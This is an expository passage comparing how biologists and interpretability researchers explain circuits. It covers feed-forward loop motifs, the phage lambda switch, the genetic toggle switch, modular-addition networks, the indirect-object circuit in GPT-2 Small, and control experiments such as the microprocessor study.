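This is a success for component-level explanation, but the prediction depended on the assumptions that Z needs both activators and that the thresholds have particular values, as well as on the wiring. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* models how the proteins bind to DNA in more detail. When Z still needs both activators, the expected delay appears across a substantial range of binding strengths. At other strengths, the loop does not noticeably delay the response to either the start or the end of a signal, except at some extreme values, where it delays only the response to the end.

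### Are the loops really unusual?

Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, repeated the count on the same *E. coli* data and reached the opposite conclusion. They also found 40 loops in the real network, coherent and incoherent together. But their random networks contained 24.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.3, whereas the original averages for the two types add up to about 7. Their z-score was 1.3, well within the range of chance. Swapping arrows to generate the random networks gave similar results, so the choice between the two standard procedures doesn't explain the discrepancy.

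Other analyses favour the original finding. *DIA-MCIS. An Importance Sampling Network Randomizer for Network Motif Discovery* (2007) held self-regulation fixed in the random networks, which changed the expected counts, but the feed-forward loop still qualified as a motif. *Patterns of subnet usage reveal distinct scales of regulation* (2010) gives the loop a z-score of 10.5 in the full *E. coli* network. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2020) fits one statistical model to several wiring patterns at once instead of using the usual random networks. This lets it test each pattern while allowing for the others, and it again finds more feed-forward loops than expected.

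Even a solid excess of loops doesn't prove that natural selection favoured the loop for its function. Konagurthu and Lesk point out that a few hubs, the nodes with the most connections, can produce many loops at once. If one hub regulates another, every target they share completes a loop. In the largest yeast network they studied, 961 of the 997 loops fell into 114 clusters, each built on a single connection between an X and a Y. One evolutionary change could therefore have created many loops, so counting each loop as separate evidence exaggerates how often the pattern evolved.

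Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, tried to separate the loops that such explanations cover from the rest. They used a newer map containing 232 loops. Hubs often shared targets in random networks too, so most of the loops they formed needed no special explanation. Loops in which Y regulates only a few operons were harder to explain this way. Some could have arisen because neighbouring operons share a stretch of control DNA, and others because duplicated genes inherited the same regulators. Duplication could account for 15 of the 40 loops in this group whose Z was not next to Y. In 20 of the other 25, X was CRP, and the genes in the loop tended to have related functions, such as importing the same sugar by two different routes. Camas and Poyatos concluded that a small subset of loops produces the statistical excess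 and looks adapted to a function.

Most of these loops overlap with others, though. In one version of the *E. coli* map, 41 of 42 feed-forward loops shared an operon or a connection with another loop, and they merged into six clusters. Of the 209 bi-fans, in which two transcription factors both regulate the same two targets, 208 merged into two clusters. Nearly all these clusters joined into one large structure. A model of an isolated loop may therefore miss inputs that change what the loop does in the cell.

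### One wiring, several functions

To find out what the bi-fan does, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, modelled five variants based on examples from yeast, with about 30 differential equations for the binding of transcription factors and the production of RNA and protein. They gave all the variants the same rate constants and tested them with steady inputs, hour-long pulses and successive pulses. One variant passed its two inputs directly to its outputs. Another made one of its proteins only when both transcription factors were present. A third had the same wiring and activating arrows as the second, but made that protein when either factor was present. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

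*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) extended the argument to every three-gene circuit in a simple model where genes are either on or off. Each circuit has a table that gives the next state of each gene for each of the eight combinations of states. The table has 3 × 8 = 24 entries of 0 or 1, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 circuits, which share 104 wiring diagrams. Payne and Wagner defined a function as a starting state paired with the stable state it leads to, or as a set of such pairs. The circuits that share a wiring diagram could perform at least 12 functions between them, and the median across diagrams was 994.

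The feed-forward loop had 64 possible pairs of starting and final states, but so did three genes with no connections. In both cases, a given circuit settles into the same final state wherever it starts, so any of the eight starting states can be paired with any of the eight final states. Counting these pairs ignores how long a circuit takes to settle, and no outside signal in the model switches X on and off, so the analysis can't capture the delay that Mangan and colleagues measured. The study shows that wiring doesn't determine which genes end up on, which is a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

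Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, answered with a broader description of behaviour. They grouped a circuit's eight states into basins, each containing all the states that lead to the same long-run outcome. If the basins contain fractions s₁, s₂ and so on of the states, their entropy is

S = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

The entropy is zero when every state leads to the same outcome, which is always the case in the feed-forward loop. A feedback loop, in which each of three genes regulates the next, can have several outcomes. One example has basins of one, one, three and three states, which gives S = 1.26. Feedback loops can also cycle endlessly through two, three or six states. So wiring constrains the general kind of behaviour but does not determine the details.

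Ahnert and Fink also compared 13 wiring patterns with their frequencies in four real networks, including a worm's nervous system. Patterns with simpler dynamics tended to be over-represented. They report a correlation of −0.79 for basin entropy, but it is calculated from the changes between consecutive patterns in a numbered list, so it depends partly on the order of the list.

Experiments in living cells support the critics on the details. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops*, identified 393 loops in *E. coli* with CRP as X. They gave cAMP, in doses from 0 to 10 millimolar, to bacteria that could neither make nor export it, and measured the activity of the target genes. Among the 202 loops with a clear response, loops of the same type produced several kinds of curve. For instance, in loops where X activates Y and Z, and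 Y represses Z, the activity of Z could rise with the dose, fall, or peak in the middle. The experiment compared doses rather than speeds, so it doesn't test the delay.

A recent attempt to explain the frequencies of different loops has a further weakness. Each of the three arrows can activate or repress, so there are eight types of feed-forward loop, and cells use some far more than others. Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, calculated how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z. They split this quantity, the mutual information, into a part carried by the two paths separately and a part due to their interaction:

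I = I_path + I_int

For one set of parameters, ranking the loop types by the size of the interaction term gave roughly the same order as ranking them by frequency in *E. coli*, but ranking them by the total did not. The initial exploration didn't reproduce the different ranking in yeast. The researchers then used the observed frequencies in both organisms as targets to search for parameters that would give both rankings, so the match is a fit rather than a prediction. The match is also hard to interpret as a benefit to the cell, because the interaction increases the information in the most common coherent loop but reduces it in the most common incoherent loop.

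### Circuits that reappear in other networks

Interpretability researchers took the word "motif" from systems biology. In 2020, Chris Olah and others used it for abstract patterns that recur inside image-recognition networks, such as a family of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. They identified these patterns by inspection, without comparing their frequency to a random baseline. Their better-known proposal, the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In*, is that separately trained networks learn analogous features and connect them in analogous circuits. If this hypothesis is right, researchers could build a catalogue of circuits and use it on new models.

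Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle. InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has a set of them that together cover all angles. Each receives positive weights from earlier neurons that detect lines and smaller curves along its preferred curve, and negative weights from neurons that detect conflicting angles. Nick Cammarata and others later tested whether this pattern could explain the detectors' behavior by setting the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand. These responded to curves much as the trained ones did.

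Olah and others found similar neurons in three more image classifiers with different designs. This is good evidence that one family of simple features recurs across networks. But all four networks learned from photographs of everyday things, where curved edges are common, so the similarity may come from the photographs more than from any general tendency of trained networks.

In language models, the best-documented case is the induction head, the later of the two attention heads that together continue A B C A B with C. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing lists of numbers. It computes a query q for the current position and a key k for each position in the text so far. Its attention from position t to position s is proportional to

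exp(q_t · k_s)

so it looks mostly at positions whose keys match the query. The induction head builds its keys from the information that the earlier head copied forward, so the key at C represents B and matches the query at the second B. Researchers test for this with random sequences that repeat, because a model cannot have memorised them.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others examined 34 language models with up to 13 billion weights. Models with at least two layers developed induction heads during a short period early in training, when they also abruptly improved at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models did neither, because the circuit needs one head to use the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the design so that every key included information about the previous item, one-layer models improved too. Ablating induction heads made small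 models worse at using earlier text. For the largest models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

Some of this agreement comes from how induction heads are defined. Researchers identify them by what they do on repeated text, so two heads can both qualify even if they find the match in different ways. Junxuan Wang and others reported in a 2025 conference paper that Mamba, which processes text by updating a running summary instead of using attention, also has a circuit for this task. The circuit resembles the one in attention-based models but handles the step from one position to the next differently.

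### A task with several solutions

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda devised a stricter test in 2023 by choosing tasks that a network can solve in more than one way. They trained small networks on groups, sets of operations that one can carry out one after another and undo. An example is the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Given shuffles a and b, the network has to name the single shuffle ab that has the same effect as both in succession. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix ρ, chosen so that

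ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

A network could therefore multiply the matrices for a and b, and then score each candidate answer c by

trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. For the right answer, the product is the matrix that changes nothing, which has the highest possible trace. Most groups have several such sets of matrices, so networks can use the same method with different ones. The modular addition networks that other researchers have taken apart use a version based on rotations.

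Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that all their networks used this general method. However, networks with different random starting weights used different sets and numbers of matrices. On this account, universality holds for the algorithm but not for the particular circuits.

Other researchers soon disputed the algorithm as well. Dashiell Stander and others studied networks trained on shuffles and found that they sorted the shuffles into classes based on smaller groups within the full group. In 2024, Wilson Wu and others combined elements of both accounts and tested explanations by trying to turn them into proofs of a network's accuracy. Their own explanation let them prove at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, while neither earlier explanation alone gave a useful guarantee. As with the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, several accounts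 looked right until someone applied a harder test. Researchers can't tell whether two networks share an algorithm until they agree on which algorithm each one uses.

### Seeds, sizes and designs

In larger models, algorithms seem more stable than individual neurons. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and others compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Curt Tigges and others followed the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The attention heads that did a job sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Similar components also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes.

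There is also evidence that different models arrange meanings in similar ways overall. In 2025, Rishi Jha and others studied models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers. They learned to translate one model's lists into another's without using any passage that both models had encoded, even when the models differed in size and design. That would be very difficult if the two arrangements had little in common. But similar arrangements don't imply similar circuits, because two networks can compute the same representation by different steps.

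Gerasimov and colleagues trained all 96 of their sparse autoencoders on activations from the same GPT-2, so their results can't determine whether universality holds. Testing that requires retraining the network itself.

These results make a catalogue of circuits a useful source of hypotheses. A researcher studying a new language model can reasonably expect it to contain induction heads, but still has to locate them and check how they work. Researchers have much less evidence about which circuits to expect for less familiar abilities.

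### Counting motifs in trained networks

None of this work establishes whether small wiring patterns recur in a trained network more often than they would by chance. In 2020, Matteo Zambra and others counted motifs in small layered networks and found that training shaped the patterns, though the choice of starting weights strongly influenced the result. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a complete count of three-node patterns in small networks whose connections can form cycles. It also tests how well structural properties predict a network's performance, but this doesn't show whether any pattern is unusually common. There appears to be no comparable count, with a suitable random baseline, for the circuits of a large language model.

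A survey of recurring circuits in a trained model would first require a graph. Attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a particular input, are an obvious starting point. But a feature usually has a slight influence on many others, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off, and the number of circuits counted will depend on it.

The random baseline would have to preserve the order of the layers. Within a single pass through a layered network, influence runs only from earlier parts to later ones, so any three nodes that all connect to one another must form a feed-forward loop rather than a cycle. Swapping arrows without regard to layers would create backward connections that the real network could not have. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of research funding, describes a similar problem with citations, which normally point to earlier work. Random swaps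 can create cycles, and deleting arrows to remove them may lower the random counts, which makes the real count look more exceptional than it is.

Keeping each node's number of connections is also important for models. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports hubs in a network trained on data from single cells, and hubs can produce loops by themselves. But this restriction makes some counts meaningless. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026) considers networks with two kinds of node, where connections run only between the kinds. If a node has d connections, the number of ways to choose k of its neighbours is

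d! / (k!(d − k)!)

If rewiring preserves each node's number of connections, a node with four connections always forms six patterns made of itself and two neighbours, so the real and random counts of this pattern are always equal. A useful survey would also apply the same graph-drawing method to a network with random weights, to check whether the method itself favours certain patterns, as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder favours absorption.

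An excess that survived these checks would show which wirings training tends to produce, but not what they do. Researchers would have to work that out in the model itself, because the function known from bacteria would not carry over directly. The loop in *E. coli* filters out short signals because Y takes time to build up, whereas a single pass through a layered network computes each activation once, with no gradual build-up.

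They could do this much more easily than biologists can. Mangan and colleagues tested one loop in one bacterium, but a researcher with access to a model could ablate Y in every loop and compare the effects. If most copies behaved alike, far fewer circuits would need separate explanations. If they varied as much as the bi-fans in Ingram's models, researchers would still have to study each copy.

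## Case studies: small systems taken apart completely

A circuit's wiring doesn't determine what it does, so researchers have to work out its function case by case. In a few small systems, they have come close to identifying every important part and its role. The classic example in biology is the switch that controls phage lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*. Biologists have studied it for more than sixty years, and they kept making unexpected findings long after they had identified the main parts.

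### The lambda switch

After lambda injects its DNA into a bacterium, the infection can go one of two ways. In lysis, the cell makes copies of the virus and then bursts. According to *Incremental and unifying modelling formalism for biological interaction networks*, this takes about 45 minutes and releases about a hundred new viruses. In lysogeny, the virus's DNA joins the bacterium's chromosome and lies dormant, and the cell's descendants inherit it.

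Two transcription factors, CI and Cro, keep the cell in one state or the other. Their genes lie side by side and are transcribed in opposite directions. Between them are two promoters, where transcription starts, and three binding sites called O_R1, O_R2 and O_R3. CI binds DNA in pairs. It attaches most readily to O_R1, and a pair bound there helps a second pair attach to O_R2. From these two sites, CI blocks transcription of *cro* and other genes needed for lysis, and speeds up transcription of its own gene. If CI becomes too abundant, it also binds O_R3 and shuts its own gene off. Cro binds O_R3 first, which stops CI production. A cell can therefore remain full of CI with almost no Cro, or the reverse.

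Damage to the bacterium's DNA flips the switch. *Host responses influence on the induction of lambda prophage* describes how the damage sets off an emergency repair response that inactivates CI. CI then no longer occupies its binding sites, the cell starts making Cro, and lysis follows irreversibly.

The change is sharp. Golding (2011), in *Decision Making in Living Cells*, reports that the fraction of cells that switch after a dose x of ultraviolet light is close to

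x⁴ / (k⁴ + x⁴)

where k is the dose that switches half of them. Half that dose switches only 6 per cent. In bacteria that lack RecA, the protein that triggers the breakdown of CI, dormancy ends spontaneously less than once in a hundred million cell generations.

### Counting the binding states

Ackers, Johnson and Shea (1982), in *Quantitative model for gene regulation by lambda phage repressor*, turned this description into a calculation. Each of the three sites is either empty or occupied by CI, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states. Each state has a weight

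exp(−G/RT) × [CI]ⁿ

Here G is the energy of the state relative to empty DNA, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, [CI] is the concentration of free CI pairs, and n is the number of pairs bound. The probability of a state is its weight divided by the sum of all eight weights. To predict a gene's activity, one adds the probabilities of the states in which the cell can transcribe it. *Thermodynamic State Ensemble Models of cis-Regulation* (Sherman and Cohen, 2012) describes the same method for promoters in general.

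A toy version with two sites shows why it matters that CI pairs help each other bind. Let x be the weight of a state with one particular site filled, and let ω be the extra factor when both sites are filled and the two pairs touch. The four states have weights 1, x, x and ωx², so

P(both filled) = ωx² / (1 + 2x + ωx²)

When x = 0.1, both sites are filled 0.8 per cent of the time if the pairs do not interact (ω = 1), and 45 per cent of the time if ω is 100. Cooperation also makes occupancy respond more steeply to concentration. Halving x lowers the 45 per cent to 19 per cent, whereas it would lower the occupancy of a single site from 45 per cent to 29 per cent. This fits the conclusion of Ackers and colleagues that cooperation between O_R1 and O_R2 helps both to keep the dormant state stable and to make the switch efficient once CI starts to disappear.

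This model comes close to an ideal component-level explanation, since it derives a gene's behaviour from the binding energies of named molecules. But even with the right model, researchers may lack the measurements to use it. *Biophysical ambiguities prevent accurate genetic prediction* extends the model to include the folding of CI. One mutation may weaken repression by making the protein unfold, and another by making it bind DNA less tightly. The two can affect the gene's activity equally but combine differently with a third mutation. Predicting the combined effect then requires measuring folding and binding separately.

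### Surprises after the parts were known

The textbook explanation relied on the order in which CI and Cro fill the three sites. In 1999 John Little and others tested it by replacing O_R3 with a copy of O_R1, or O_R1 with a copy of O_R3, so that the two outer sites were the same. The altered viruses could still lie dormant, switch and kill their hosts, but differed from normal viruses in how easily they switched. *Dynamics of gene regulatory networks and their dependence on network topology* modelled a wide range of orderings of the binding strengths on a computer and found just two stable behaviours for every variant. The ordering therefore refines the switch but is not essential to its basic operation. Biologists have since found similar robustness in many other circuits.

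The three-site model also left out lambda's second group of binding sites, O_L, about 2,300 letters of DNA away. CI molecules bound at the two groups can join up and pull the DNA between them into a loop. Hensel, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Transcription-Factor-Mediated DNA Looping*, attached differently coloured fluorescent proteins near the two groups and measured the distance between them in living cells. They estimated that the DNA was looped 79 per cent of the time. When they disabled either O_R3 or its distant counterpart O_L3, the cells made about 2.5 times as much CI RNA. So CI's ability to limit its own production depends on O_L3, which Ackers's model did not include. Deleting all of O_L, however, raised CI RNA by only about 40 per cent, which suggests that looping can also increase production when O_R3 is free. A model with all six sites has 64 states, before counting loops.

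The *lac* operon, a group of *E. coli* genes for digesting lactose, has a similar history. François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained its control with a single repressor that blocks the genes until lactose is available. Their explanation was correct but incomplete. Biologists later found that strong transcription also requires CRP, the same activator as in the arabinose loop, and that the repressor can loop DNA too.

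The events just after infection proved harder to explain. The outcome depends heavily on another viral protein, CII, which starts the production of CI, so the competition between CI and Cro explains it only in part. In 1998 Adam Arkin and others simulated the chemical reactions involved and argued that chance fluctuations lead identical cells to different outcomes. This became the accepted view, but later experiments complicated it, and Golding (2018) calls lambda an "ambiguous paradigm" for randomness in cells.

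Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, filmed fluorescent viruses infecting single bacteria. Dormancy was more common when more viruses entered a cell, and when the cell was short. The obvious explanation was the concentration of viral DNA, which is roughly m/l for m viruses in a cell of length l. But cells with the same m/l and different numbers of viruses had different outcomes. The data fitted a formula in which each virus independently goes one way or the other, and the cell survives only if all of them go dormant:

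P(dormancy) = [f(m/l)]ᵐ

One virus in a cell of typical length and two viruses in a cell twice as long are at the same concentration, so the fitted curve gives each virus the same 42 per cent chance of going dormant. The short cell therefore has a 42 per cent chance of surviving, but the long cell has a 0.42², or 18 per cent, chance because both viruses must go dormant. Some of the apparent randomness thus came from quantities that earlier experiments had not measured. Nobody could explain how viruses act separately when they share one small cell, where proteins mix within seconds.

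Biologists are still working out why the number of viruses matters, since each extra virus brings a copy of every gene and so should speed up both routes equally. In *Counting to two*, Harju, Guessous and colleagues (2026) propose a minimal model in which a bacterial enzyme breaks down the protein that favours dormancy. The lysis protein builds up in proportion to the square of time, while the dormancy protein soon slows to a rise proportional to time. Infection by a single virus therefore usually ends in lysis. With two viruses, the dormancy protein can reach its threshold before the enzyme has had much effect. The amount of viral DNA needed for dormancy varies as the square of the enzyme's speed, so slowing the enzyme by 30 per cent roughly halves the requirement, from two viruses to one. Although the model leaves out all early interactions among the viral proteins, it predicts, without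 fitting, that about 40 per cent of single infections end in dormancy, at the top of the measured range of 20 to 40 per cent.

Golding describes an even simpler theory of how long dormancy lasts. Cells make CI in random bursts, on average R per generation. If a cell goes a whole generation without a burst, growth dilutes its CI until the switch flips. For bursts that occur independently, the chance of this is

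S = e⁻ᴿ

or about one in 22,000 for R = 10 and one in 485 million for R = 20. The formula ignores Cro and CI's control of its own gene, yet it came close to the measured rates for normal lambda and a series of mutants. Higher-level theories can therefore do well even in molecular biology's favourite circuit. This one still depended on the earlier dissection, because researchers had to know that CI maintains dormancy before they could choose its bursts as the quantity to measure. They also estimated R by counting CI RNA molecules in individual cells and did not derive it from the properties of the molecules.

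### Building a switch from parts

Building a circuit tests an explanation differently from removing parts of an existing circuit. Monod and Jacob claimed in 1961 that known genetic elements could form circuits of any desired stability. McAdams and Arkin (2000) quoted this claim and judged that, almost forty years later, the engineering of such circuits was still at an early stage.

One of the first successes was a switch made of two genes whose proteins repress each other, which Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000) describe in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*. In a symmetrical version of their theory, the amounts u and v of the two proteins change as

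du/dt = α/(1 + vⁿ) − u

dv/dt = α/(1 + uⁿ) − v

where α is the maximum rate of production and n measures how sharply repression sets in. Let α be 10. If n = 1, the system always settles at u = v = 2.7, so it has no memory. If n = 2, it settles at either u = 9.9 and v = 0.1 or the reverse. There is also a balance point at u = v = 2, but the slightest disturbance pushes the system away from it. Mutual repression alone is not enough, and sharpness of the kind that cooperative binding provides makes the difference.

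The real circuit worked in *E. coli*. A brief exposure to a chemical or to heat switched the bacteria from one state to the other, where they stayed. One version used a heat-sensitive form of CI as a repressor. Gardner and colleagues showed that two mutually repressing genes are enough for a stable switch, without looping or a protein that activates its own gene. This result doesn't show whether lambda works so simply. Similarly, the artificial curve detectors that Cammarata and others built by setting weights by hand show that a proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, but not whether a trained network uses it.

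### Addition on a clock

The closest counterpart to lambda in interpretability is a small network that adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 with a modulus of 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113², or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but got most of the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the others then rose rapidly to almost perfect, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

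The network places each number a on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines two numbers with the school formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally it gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

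On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The numbers 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°, which add up to 420°, the same as 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, only slightly less. With k = 5, each hour is 150°, so 2 still scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else. The trained network used five frequencies in this way.

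Nanda and colleagues supported this explanation with unusually thorough tests. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. When they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from simple formulas, each using a single frequency, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. The other 79 neurons fitted the formulas less well, so even this analysis is not quite complete.

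The explanation also let the researchers track the circuit during training by removing the five frequencies at different stages. They found that it formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, which the accuracy curve did not show. The sudden improvement came only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The researchers could not predict when it would happen.

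### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks solve the same problem differently. Ziqian Zhong and others, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), called the method above the Clock and found that networks of similar design often prefer another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies at an angle of w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite, and at a distance from the centre of

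|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. For 8 and 6 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at 210°, and twice that is again 420°, or two o'clock. But 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The network needs other frequencies for such pairs. Researchers can therefore tell the two kinds of network apart by checking whether the strength of the output depends on the difference between a and b, as it does in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network.

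Small changes in the network's width or attention strength could cause a sharp transition between the Clock and Pizza methods. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel. Generalizing from even a careful analysis of a Clock network would therefore have led to wrong conclusions about closely related networks.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders from dividing a number from 0 to 11 by 3 and by 4 determine the number. If the remainders are 1 and 2, the number is 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. The sets can only be approximate because 113 is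 prime.

Clocks and Pizzas therefore count as one algorithm or two depending on the level of description, just as dominance counts as one phenomenon or several molecular mechanisms. The abstract account explains why both kinds of network succeed, but predicting which pairs of numbers will give a weak output requires knowing which kind the network is. Periodic features also appear outside these designs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them, along with the same angle formulas, in an image-generating model trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

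### A circuit in a language model

GPT-2 Small is harder to study because it wasn't trained for one narrow task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They attributed this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

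The main steps are simple. Early heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and make it more likely to be predicted next.

Wang and colleagues set three standards for such an explanation. Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the whole model. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when the same heads are removed from both, which would not happen if the circuit lacked an important part. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. The circuit alone retained 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name. It did less well on completeness, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model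 very differently.

The circuit was hard to find partly because it was redundant. When the researchers disabled the main name-movers, the model's preference fell by only about 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. A simple ablation would have made the name-movers seem unimportant.

In 2024 Joseph Miller and others cast doubt on the 87 per cent figure when they found that such scores change considerably with the details of the ablation, such as whether researchers replace the other activations with averages or with values from another sentence. The same year, Jatin Nainani and others tried prompts in which both names appear twice. An algorithm that looks for the repeated name should fail on these prompts, but the circuit still did well, using the same heads with some additional connections. This result casts more doubt on the description of what the heads do than on the list of heads.

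The circuit also explains GPT-2 Small's successes better than its failures. The model chose the right name for 79.7 per cent of the prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). An account of how the heads find the right name doesn't by itself identify the prompts the model will get wrong.

The circuit is now so well known that it is a doubtful test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that has read about it can describe it without having found anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description by OpenAI's GPT-5 that gets the main types of head right but credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

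### Why these systems were tractable

Lambda has few genes, and its two outcomes are easy to tell apart because the bacterium either bursts or survives. Biologists could also breed thousands of mutants and study CI and its binding sites in a test tube. The engineers who built the toggle switch chose its parts themselves. The addition network does only one thing, researchers can test it on every possible input, and mathematicians already had tools for describing periodic functions. Wang and colleagues had none of these advantages with GPT-2 as a whole, so they created similar conditions by studying a single sentence pattern with two candidate names and a one-word answer.

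Researchers can do the same with a much larger model, but they explain only its behaviour on the chosen pattern. They can't check the explanation against all inputs, as Nanda and colleagues could, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries allows more than 10⁷⁰ texts of just fifteen entries. Even a modest change, repeating both names, exposed a gap in the published algorithm.

Another obstacle, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledged, is that a single small circuit required a lot of manual work. AI agents may be able to take over much of this work, but it is less clear what they should check their results against. Researchers can calculate the right answer to an addition problem with a formula, and they know which name completes the sentence about Mary. Someone who asks how a large model chooses between two business plans has no such formula, and probably cannot say in advance which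 variables the explanation should contain.

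## Control experiments: do the methods work on systems already understood?

Researchers explaining a system for the first time have no known answer to check their explanation against, but they can test their methods on a system they already understand. A method deserves less trust on a harder system if it misses the known answer or finds meaning in a system that contains none.

### A broken radio

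The biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, yet he felt that the more facts biologists collected, the less they understood. So in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), he imagined how biologists would repair an old transistor radio made of about a hundred components if they knew only that it was supposed to play music.

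They would open many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and see which damage stopped the music. One researcher would find that the radio needs a long extendable object and name it the Most Important Component. A rival would find radios that play without it but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The dispute would last until someone discovered a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. The two objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, but nobody could learn that from names based only on what happened when a part was missing.

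Lazebnik acknowledged that this catalogue would sometimes be enough. If one part has burnt out, the biologists can replace it, much as doctors look for the single faulty molecule behind a disease. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are badly tuned. Those parts look normal and have the right connections, so the catalogue doesn't reveal the fault.

Lazebnik proposed a formal, quantitative language like that of electronics. An engineer's diagram uses standard symbols and gives a capacitor's capacitance rather than its colour, so any engineer can read it, recognise modules such as amplifiers, and calculate what the circuit will do. Lazebnik hoped that systems biology would bring such methods into ordinary research. Some colleagues thought cells were too complex for these methods. He replied that an approach that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated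 one.

That reply is a good argument against relying on removal experiments alone, but a weaker one for adopting a formal language as the remedy. Engineers understand radios partly because other engineers built them from standard modules, and cells may not contain comparable modules. A formal language also needs a known structure to describe, and Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken partly because its circuit diagram was lost.

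### Three games on one chip

Lazebnik's test was a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real one in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They tested the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) and all their connections. The reconstruction was accurate enough to run the original games in simulation.

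Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which store one byte each. The adder consists of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this explanation. The behaviours they studied were the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

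They first damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to one more than the total.) Those 186 carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game needs whichever operations its program uses, so it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. The program itself is stored outside the processor, in memory.

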